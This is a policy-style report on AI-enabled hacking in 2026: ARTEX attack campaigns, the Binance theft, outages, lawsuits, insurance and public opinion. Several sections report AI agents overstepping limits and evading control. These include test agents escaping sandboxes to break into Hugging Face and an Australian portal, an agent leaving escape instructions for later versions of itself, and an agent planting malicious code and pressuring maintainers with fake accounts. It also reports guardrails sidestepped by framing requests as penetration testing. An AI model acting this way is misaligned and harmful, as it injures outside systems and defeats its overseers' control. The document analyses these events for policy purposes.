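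Most countries reported improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters generally improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. This held after accounting for income, type of hazard and starting scores. For example, Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than usual, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 on a five-point scale while Japan's barely changed.

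This study is the best evidence here against the claim that harm reliably improves policy, because the researchers didn't choose countries whose stories were dramatic. But governments graded themselves, and four years may be too short for some reforms. A flood also has no manufacturer to sue or ban, so the result applies more to defensive responses than to restrictive ones. Still, most of the responses in the table were defensive, and the study suggests that such a table makes them look more dependable than they are.

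Stories about missed warnings have a different bias. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA recalls the signs before the 11 September 2001 attacks, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. She argues that governments too often wait for certainty, though she admits that the signs look much clearer afterwards. Nobody keeps a comparable list of alarming signs that came to nothing, so it's hard to know how often officials who ignored a warning were careless and how often they were right.

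### What the restrictive cases had in common

The thalidomide law, the Montreal Protocol and the 2014 research pause all restricted something dangerous, and they had three things in common. People agreed on the source of the danger, which was a drug, a group of chemicals or careless laboratories. A remedy was available, whether Kefauver's bill, DuPont's substitutes or withholding money. And the activity was concentrated enough to control, because drug companies needed the FDA's permission to sell in America, a few companies made most CFCs, and the government funded much of the research.

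Three cases prove very little, and it's easy to find common features after the fact. Organised support probably matters too. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* reports that opponents of nuclear power in Germany and Finland found strong political allies and largely stopped new plants, while the French movement found few allies and failed, even though public support for nuclear power was similar in these countries.

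Ransomware also fits the pattern, because it lacked two of the features. The gangs were the obvious culprits, but governments could not reach them, and millions of legitimate users also used their tools, such as encryption and cryptocurrency. Governments found it easier to help the victims than to restrict the criminals.

In AI, the companies that sell access to the most capable closed models resemble drug companies, because they are few and a government can order them to stop. A suitable remedy might look like the one proposed in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), which borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Developers would have to argue in advance that a model was safe to release. They would then have 24 hours to report anything that weakened the argument, and a government agency could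 order every relevant developer to fix the same problem. With those powers already in law, an agency could act as quickly as the TSA did in 2021. But Ortega's proposal covers only models released to the public, so it could miss a break-in during a company's internal tests, like the one at Hugging Face.

Open-weight models are closer to ransomware tools, and governments have already had trouble restricting software that nobody can recall. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency program that North Korean hackers had used to hide stolen money. Its core ran on a public network and its creators had given up the ability to change it, so people could still use it after the sanctions. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning code that nobody owned or controlled, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following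 March.

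## Whether the hacking of 2026 was visible and blamed on AI

The disasters that led to restrictions had a cause most people could name, such as a drug or a group of chemicals. The hacking of 2026 had many causes, including old software, careless staff, criminals, spies and AI, and victims often couldn't tell how much each had contributed. The attacks could serve as warnings about AI only if the public saw the damage and believed AI had helped cause it.

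For most of a year, the public saw very little of AI-enabled hacking. Anthropic announced the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, about two months after detecting it. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, neither the thefts from Mexican government agencies that winter nor the automated ransomware attacker that Sysdig described on 1 July 2026 drew much attention.

### Break-ins by the laboratories' own agents

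This changed because of hacks that nobody had intended. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal with data on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened files without permission. The Straits Times' *South Korea's Lee Jae Myung says AI appears to have been used* describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australian officials disclosed it only in September. OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to testify in Australia's Parliament on 6 October, according to The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026).

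The attack on Hugging Face came in July, while OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. That model and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got past a long series of security barriers, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They did so by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which made the case more serious than three break-ins that Anthropic then found in its own records. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August. The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI cited reports of earlier warning signs inside the company, including an agent that had left later versions of itself instructions for escaping.

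Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Lake reports that when the agent couldn't solve a problem within the rules, it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers, who refused to accept the code.

The evidence that AI did these things is very strong, because the companies that ran the agents could read the records of what the agents had done, and said publicly that AI was responsible. But first reports can still be wrong. In October, Anthropic told Axios that a Claude model had got around a paywall to reach election data in the US state of Georgia. Within days, state officials said Anthropic had confirmed that the model had used a public website and bypassed nothing. An AI research firm also said agents had tried to hack a Canadian government site, but Canada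 found no sign of a break-in.

None of these cases did much harm. They also show little about criminals, who direct AI at their victims on purpose.

### One tool behind many attacks

Misuse became easier to trace in the autumn because many attackers used the same software. In July a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which a company lets someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. The program divides the work among several AI agents, which scan the target, look for flaws and try to exploit them, choosing each step based on earlier results (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

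On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August. The copies it examined ran mostly on DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, capable and showed no guardrails when users presented their requests as penetration testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, but others kept sharing copies.

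The clearest case is a series of attacks on South Korean financial companies. Park (2026) reports in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that seven firms lost information on more than 67,000 people. Among the banks that had given figures by 6 October, Shinhan Bank had the largest leak, which affected about 25,000 customers, while Hana Bank reported 89. President Lee Jae Myung said that day that there were signs of AI in some of the attacks.

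The security firm CrowdStrike later said the attacker had used ARTEX and Claude Code. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the company as having "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. CrowdStrike based this partly on prompts the attacker had typed in Chinese, which are also good evidence that the attacker used AI. Investigators can therefore be fairly sure that an attacker used AI while knowing little about the attacker.

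Published numbers for these campaigns often mix up targets and victims. The FBI linked ARTEX to an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. Infosecurity Magazine writes that ARTEX "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this is how many the attackers tried to enter. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That is about 7% of the targets. A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. Some victims may not have noticed yet, but headlines that count targets can make the damage look more than ten times as large as what has been confirmed.

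A low success rate matters less when each attempt costs little. In South Korea, police arrested seven members of a gang that had attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stolen about 8.2 million records. Amazon set up decoy systems and recorded agents searching for other people's passwords to commercial AI models. It believed with moderate confidence that these were ARTEX agents. The attackers used stolen credentials to pay for further searches, so some victims paid for attacks on others.

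### The attacks on Japanese companies

Japan had far larger leaks but weaker evidence that AI was involved. The parcel company Sagawa Express reported the loss of about 53 million records and the games company Capcom about 11 million, according to Mynavi News' *企業への不正アクセスが急増* (2026). Times Car, a car-sharing service, said hackers had probably taken data from 6.6 million accounts, including photographs of driving licences, which criminals could use to open bank accounts in other people's names.

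Public notices of unauthorised access rose suddenly in October, but the attacks themselves seem to have built up earlier. Toyo Keizai's *不正アクセス急増の深層* (2026) counted notices by listed companies with "unauthorised access" in the title, and found six in August, eight in September and 63 in the first 24 days of October. Japanese customers of the security firm Check Point each faced an average of 2,000 attacks a week in October, 82% more than a year before but fewer than the 2,319 in September, according to HeadTopics' *日本のサイバー攻撃増加率、世界平均を大幅に上回る82%、AI活用背景に*. Another security firm, Trend Micro, had counted 600 disclosed intrusions in Japan by the end of September, already more than the 593 in all of 2025, as SBS's *AI 업은 해킹에 일본 열도도 몸살…기업·지자체 정보 유출 급증* reports.

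Companies can take weeks to discover a break-in and announce it, which would explain much of the difference. Check Point counts attacks whether or not they work, so attackers may also have made fewer attempts in October but succeeded more often.

According to UA.News' *Japan has declared a state of emergency in cyberspace*, the *Financial Times* reported in early October that nobody had yet established a direct link between the Japanese attacks and AI. The best evidence of a link came on 19 October from the security arm of GMO, a Japanese internet company. It examined the infrastructure behind one set of attacks, confirmed that the attackers were running ARTEX, and counted about 20 targets, nearly all Japanese. It also found six more servers that attackers were using with AI. Eight of the companies it identified as targets had disclosed leaks in September or October.

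Jiji Press' *Chinese AI Tool Likely Used in Cyberattacks on Japan Firms* (2026) reports that ARTEX was on all six servers, but Mynavi News' *日本企業へのサイバー攻撃に中国発AIツール「ARTEX」悪用、標的は約20社* (2026) says that GMO had not confirmed this and that not all of the 20 targets were broken into. GMO sells security services, and other companies in its group had been breached that autumn, so it had some reason to prefer an explanation that made the attacks look hard to stop.

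But others found similar activity. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer security incidents, worked with foreign security firms and found about 1,000 servers that had probably been used for AI-driven attacks on websites worldwide since October. Most of them hosted ARTEX or similar tools, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*. The security firm TrendAI studied three campaigns aimed mainly at Japan. In one, 44 AI agents shared the work, from scouting to writing reports, but TrendAI confirmed serious breaches at only some of the 19 or more organisations the agents tested. In another, TrendAI had no direct evidence of AI use and inferred it from the style of the attackers' scripts, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026).

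There is therefore strong evidence that attackers used AI against many Japanese companies, but not that AI caused most of the leaks, because GMO's finding covers only eight of the dozens of companies that reported them. On 20 October the minister in charge of cybersecurity, Toshiharu Furukawa, said only that the government was still analysing whether attackers had misused AI. South Korea's president had been quicker to mention AI after a leak less than a hundredth the size of Sagawa's.

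### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, more than four times the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft too.

The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI in the attack. Binance's preliminary report of 3 November gave some evidence of it. According to The Block's summary, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the hackers infected one engineer's computer in June through a doctored installation file. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the hackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they lured another employee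 into a fake job interview and had him download a coding exercise that contained malware. On 20 October they used this second employee's computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the machines of two more engineers. One of those machines had permission to install software on Binance's systems, and nine days later the hackers used it to run the script that began the theft.

So AI helped with one important step. The hackers got in by deceiving employees, which criminals did long before AI. The account comes from the victim and doesn't establish whether the hackers could have reached the other two engineers without the tool. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist* that the analytics firm Chainalysis saw signs of automation in the way the hackers moved the money afterwards. But ordinary software can make thousands of transfers in a short time, so this is weak evidence of AI.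 If hacking counts as AI-enabled only when AI does a material part of the work, Binance is a borderline case.

The theft was highly visible, but its effect on customers was fairly mild. Binance stopped withdrawals for several days, promised to cover every loss, and said that it and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. By one estimate, another $2.4 billion could no longer be recovered by then.

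### What the security firms counted

The broadest measure of the wave is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, which Newsbomb's *Αυξάνονται ραγδαία οι κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με τη βοήθεια AI* (2026) dates to 30 November. Most of the firms reported large increases in October, and many put them between 30% and 100%. These are the figures that individual firms gave, as reported by The Business Times:

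| Firm | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold increase in regular customers' calls for emergency help |
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled from October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% from October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases up about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% from October 2025 |
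| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41% from October 2025, severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% from October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents flat |

The median among these 12 firms is a rise of about two-thirds. This is only a rough guide, because some firms counted break-ins and others counted calls, and they didn't all compare October with the same period. The firms also didn't count how many of the attacks involved AI. Several blamed AI for the increase, and the spread of tools like ARTEX makes that plausible, but the disclosure of the PHP flaws that month would also have led worried companies to call for help.

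All of these firms make or sell something that people buy more of when they fear hackers, which is a reason to treat their reports with caution. But that motive doesn't explain why Sophos and Huntress reported no increase, or why Rapid7's Christiaan Beek warned against the story that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Firms also lose money when they turn customers away, and Sygnia rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Charles Carmakal of Google's Mandiant said that response firms across the industry were refusing most organisations that approached them, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

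Refusals can inflate the count of requests. Suppose 100 companies need help and each calls one firm after another until one accepts. The firms receive 100 requests if they accept every one, but about 200 if they turn down half, even though no more companies need help. Refusals could therefore turn a moderate rise in attacks into a much larger rise in calls, but they can't explain why the firms reached capacity.

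Counts of completed cases have the opposite problem, because a firm with no spare staff can't take on more cases even if there are more victims. Sophos's extra hours suggest each case took more work. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, which is reassuring, but it comes from one firm, and at least one of the three firms that reported a rise of about two-thirds seems to have been counting critical cases.

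### The outages of November

No one has shown that hacking caused the outages that disrupted the most American lives that autumn. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. The next day a communications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to ground flights nationwide for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had failures on 16 November, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down a day later.

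Many people suspected hackers. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television on 16 November that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. In the same interview he repeated an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs rewriting their own code had overwhelmed older systems, but he gave no technical evidence. Hindustan Times based the headline of its report, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), on this theory. The day after the interview, Mullin blamed ageing computer systems.

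The published explanations mostly support his later answer. Investigators of the air traffic failure focused on a newly installed router in Arkansas, which flooded an old communications system with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and JPMorgan a software bug. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that only the NSA's outage was explicitly and publicly linked to AI. The agency's systems failed to restart properly after staff installed fixes for the AI-discovered PHP flaws. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, as saying of the outages, "AI based cyberattacks are happening, but this ain't that."

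Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, thought the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), two unnamed sources told the news site Nextgov that most of the outages seemed to come from the rush to use AI to repair flaws. If they are right, AI contributed indirectly to more of the outages than officials acknowledged, but not through hacking.

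Wrongly blaming AI for a hack can help the case for restrictions for a while, because voters respond to what they believe happened. But it can also damage that case, because people who hear officials blame AI one day and old computers the next have reason to doubt later claims about AI, even true ones. The explanation officials settled on, old computers, also points to buying new equipment as a defensive remedy.

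### How much people saw, and how bad it was

By November the wave of attacks was visible to anyone who followed the news, and in Japan and South Korea to millions of people whose data had leaked. Few of them were affected as directly as motorists were by the attack on Colonial Pipeline, because a leaked address usually doesn't disrupt a person's daily life. The wave also looked more sudden than it was. Mandiant had been unusually busy for 12 months, and much of October's shock came from companies disclosing attacks close together.

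The evidence of AI's role was strongest in the incidents that did the least damage. OpenAI and Anthropic could document what their own agents had done, but those agents hurt few people. Binance lost the most money, but AI played only a supporting role, and the air traffic failure that stranded the most travellers had no known connection to AI. This is awkward for people who expect visible harm to lead to bans, because a politician who wants one dramatic example of AI causing serious damage has to exaggerate either AI's part or the damage.

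These attacks were far from a catastrophe. Most of the harm fell on individuals and single companies, and no attack stopped an essential service for long. The criminals also had trouble keeping up, and when one American company tried to pay a ransom in October, the gang replied that it was busy and would return when it had capacity. The shortage of help for victims is more worrying. In October, some companies whose data had been stolen and held for ransom could not find anyone to take their case, and a catastrophe is partly defined by the failure of institutions to respond.

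## Lawsuits and liability for AI-enabled hacking

The victims of the hacking in 2026 could sue under existing law. If enough of them won, AI companies would have a financial reason to be careful whatever legislators did. But every claimant has to name a defendant and prove what they did wrong, and in an ordinary AI-enabled hack the person most at fault is a criminal nobody can identify.

### From a break-in to a judgment

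Suppose an unknown hacker uses an open-weight model to break into a payroll company, copies its files and locks its computers for a week. The company loses customers and pays for repairs, its clients can't pay their staff on time, and those staff find their bank details for sale online. The victims might sue the hacker, the payroll company, the maker of the software the hacker exploited, or the developer of the AI model.

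The hacker is clearly liable, but the victims don't know who it is, and a judgment is worth little in a country that won't enforce it.

The payroll company is the easiest to sue. The staff would probably accuse it of negligence, and would have to prove that it owed them reasonable care, that its security fell short, that this let the hacker in, and that they lost something as a result. Many people whose data has leaked fail at the last step. The US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that claimants need a concrete injury to get damages in federal court, so staff whose accounts are still untouched may have no case there. The payroll company's clients may struggle to recover purely financial losses, because American courts often refuse damages for these in negligence cases and expect businesses to cover them in their contracts.

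Software licences usually limit the maker's liability. A victim of the PHP flaws could in theory sue the tiny PHP Foundation, but its software is free and comes without a warranty. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a dangerous defect even if it was careful, but it mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's suicide, and the parties settled before trial.

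To win against the AI developer, the victims would have to show that the hacker used its model and couldn't have carried out the attack without it. Shumaker's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker* tells lawyers to expect disputes over attribution and causation. The hacker of September 2026 used DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, so either company could argue that the hacker could have succeeded with the other's product alone. Courts are also reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime unless the crime was foreseeable.

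Even a successful claim can take years. Hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Equifax agreed to settle in 2019, but appeals delayed the first payments to victims until late 2022. An AI model that a hacker used would be obsolete long before a case like that ended.

### Hacking law and the problem of intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a bank can be as guilty as someone who types the commands. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that President Trump ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to prioritise such cases (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Police sometimes find the culprits, as the arrests of the ARTEX gang in South Korea showed. In 2025 Japanese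 police arrested three teenagers who had used ChatGPT to help build a program to get into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile. But prosecuting hackers does not restrict the models they used.

When a laboratory's own agent breaks into a computer system, the laboratory is easy to identify and may already have published an account of what happened. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack. He said the result would read like an indictment that included a confession.

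An employee who broke in would have meant to, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. That makes a criminal case difficult, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to a CFAA charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied that only the first company could claim ignorance, because after several such hacks everyone knows what the agents can do. But running agents while knowing that they sometimes break out of tests would usually count as recklessness rather than intent.

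One part of the CFAA covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and "recklessly" cause damage. Cohen and colleagues argue that it could apply to a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves the model able to reach the internet. However, "recklessly" applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

One of their precedents, the Robert Morris case, has the same limitation. In 1988 Morris released a self-copying program that disabled computers across the early internet, and an appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to cause damage. But he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's staff intended anything similar. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds much the same gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

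Victims can sue under the CFAA themselves, usually if they lost at least $5,000, but they must prove a violation. The act also rules out claims for negligent software design, so it offers little against a developer whose only fault was releasing a dangerous model. Developers may also benefit from *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a 2026 ruling about an AI agent that helps people use websites. The court held that the user, not the AI tool, had accessed the site. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) stresses that this depended on the facts, including how the system was built. An AI company could cite the ruling when a customer uses its model to hack, but it's less useful when no customer asked for the break-in.

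Some people want criminal charges anyway. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, told Lake that whoever owns an AI system should be criminally responsible if it hacks, since the owner also takes the profits. He thinks companies should test models only on computers with no internet connection. But Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that negligence isn't enough for crimes that require knowledge. Congress would probably have to create a new offence of careless testing. It did something similar for pollution with the Clean Water Act, under which a company can commit a crime through negligence.

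The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested a much narrower policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), he told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, but that it couldn't punish people who lawfully created a model that a criminal later modified. Under that policy, neither OpenAI nor most developers of open-weight models would face much risk of prosecution.

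### Suits against the laboratories

Negligence law fits break-ins by the laboratories' own agents better than hacking law does, because the victim doesn't have to prove intent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the laboratories to the owner of a tiger who leaves its cage unlocked. That comparison may understate their liability, because under common law the owner of a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked, though no court has applied that rule to AI. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. But the agents did little damage, so the victims can recover little money.

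California can sue without having lost money. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes. He alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading the public about the safety of its tests and letting agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also argues that the tests are a public nuisance because the danger they pose to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs their social value.

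According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*), whereas OpenAI had called it unprecedented. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

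Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. But courts can count many more violations than that. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted each piece of misleading material as a separate violation. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices could restrict AI development more than a fine would.

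These laws may not cover a laboratory's internal tests. MLex (2026) reports that some observers think state consumer protection laws are a poor fit for tests of products that aren't on sale. Bonta's claim about misleading statements partly avoids this objection, because OpenAI made those statements to the public even though the tests were private.

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits filed a lawsuit in the same court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to block further AI development by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings of catastrophe and repeats the paywall claim that Georgia officials had already rejected.

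The nonprofits may struggle to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private claimants under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, though the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation's staff time can count as such a loss. Even if the nonprofits win, the order would bind only five American companies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act nationwide against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In a case against the hotel company Wyndham, an appeals court agreed in 2015 that poor data security can meet this test. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, cites the FTC's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess as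 a precedent for expecting companies to guard against known kinds of attack.

The FTC is best able to act against a breached company that was careless with its customers' data. It could also act against an AI developer that made false promises about safety, but an agent that breaks into another business during a test may not injure consumers. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

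On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that included Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, public anger over the attack can't have prompted it. Investigators normally collect documents and testimony before the commission decides whether to bring a case.

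By mid-November 2026, no court had issued a major judgment on who must pay for AI-enabled hacking, and the California case still consisted of allegations. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, so attorneys general had been quicker to sue over what the chatbot told people than over hacking.

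### The European Union's product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A criminal's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes. If hackers use a defect in a home router to wipe a family's photographs, the router's maker may have to pay in full.

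AI developers have less to fear from the directive. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and it covers data that a hacker destroyed or corrupted but not data that was merely copied. People whose details leak would have to use the EU's privacy law instead. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers might not qualify, but a court would still have to decide whether the model's ability to hack makes it defective. The directive doesn't cover an agent in an internal test, because the agent isn't on the market. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

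### Arguments over relying on the courts

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI companies liable for what they build. Uren (2026) takes up this argument in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* and sees the laboratories' hacks as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Wargames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* argues more generally that long-standing property and contract principles can handle new technology, while laws written out of fear tend to be brittle. Lawsuits can also uncover facts, because American courts make each side hand over relevant documents. California may therefore learn what OpenAI's staff knew before July.

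These arguments are much stronger for the laboratories' own agents than for criminals with open-weight models, which are beyond any laboratory's control.

Delay is a serious objection to relying on lawsuits, even when the defendant is known. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* argues that American law punishes hackers only after the damage is done, and favors letting victims interrupt an attack under way. Nuisance suits can be particularly slow. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can order a company to stop while a case continues, but the claimant usually has to show a good chance of winning, which is difficult when no court has decided a similar case.

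Liability could also discourage people from looking for security flaws. A researcher who uses AI to probe a company's website may break the same law as a hacker. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises companies to publish rules on what testing they allow and to avoid "reflexive legal threats", which can deter researchers who want to help.

Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, and that the break-ins came to light because Anthropic reviewed its own records. California's figure of 80 incidents also came from a company, OpenAI. If courts punish companies for what they disclose, others may become less willing to look for problems and may keep fewer records. A legal duty to report, with higher penalties for concealment, would reduce this problem.

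### How insurers pass on legal risk

Insurers can make companies pay for legal risk before any court has ruled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer thinks an AI developer has a 5% annual chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit. The expected cost is $10 million a year, so the insurer charges at least that. If it thinks testing models on disconnected computers would cut the chance to 2%, it can offer a discount of up to $6 million. The developer then has a reason to change its tests even if nobody has sued it. An insurer that has compensated a hacking victim can often sue whoever caused the loss, and it can afford a long case better than most victims can.

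Ransomware gives some evidence that insurers can push potential victims to improve their security. In the last quarter of 2021, American companies were paying more than twice as much for cyber insurance as a year earlier, according to the insurance broker Marsh. Many insurers also began refusing to cover companies that lacked basic protections, such as a second check at login. Those demands made companies harder to hack but did not limit the tools hackers used.

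An insurer can also exclude a risk. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyber attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business without cover has to bear the loss itself, so it may stop using the AI product or demand that the supplier promise to pay for such losses.

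Catastrophes are much harder to insure. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's November share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster would be large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further financial reason to prevent a larger one.

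## Public alarm and the 2026 elections

Courts and insurers may take years to change what AI companies do, but American voters could respond to the worst hacking much sooner. The midterm elections fell on 3 November 2026, five days after the Binance theft. By then most Americans thought AI-enabled hacking was a serious risk, and many disliked AI in general. But polls had found widespread fear of hackers and distrust of AI well before the summer's attacks, and the AI issue that candidates fought over was data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models.

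### Opinion before and after the attacks

Americans feared hackers long before AI made hacking cheap. Gallup (2014) found that 69% worried frequently or occasionally about hackers stealing card details they had used in shops, more than worried about any other crime on its list. Security Magazine's *Cybercrimes Remain Most Worrisome to Americans* gives 71% for a similar question in 2018. Hiester's *Public sees crime levels as less problematic than in years past* reports that 69% worried about identity theft in October 2025. The questions differ, but the level of worry barely changed over eleven years that included the Equifax theft and the Colonial Pipeline attack. This worry evidently did not force governments to restrict very much in that time.

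Consumer Reports polled nearly 5,000 adults in March and April 2026 and found that 90% had encountered a digital scam or cyberattack and 17% had lost money to a security breach (CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*).

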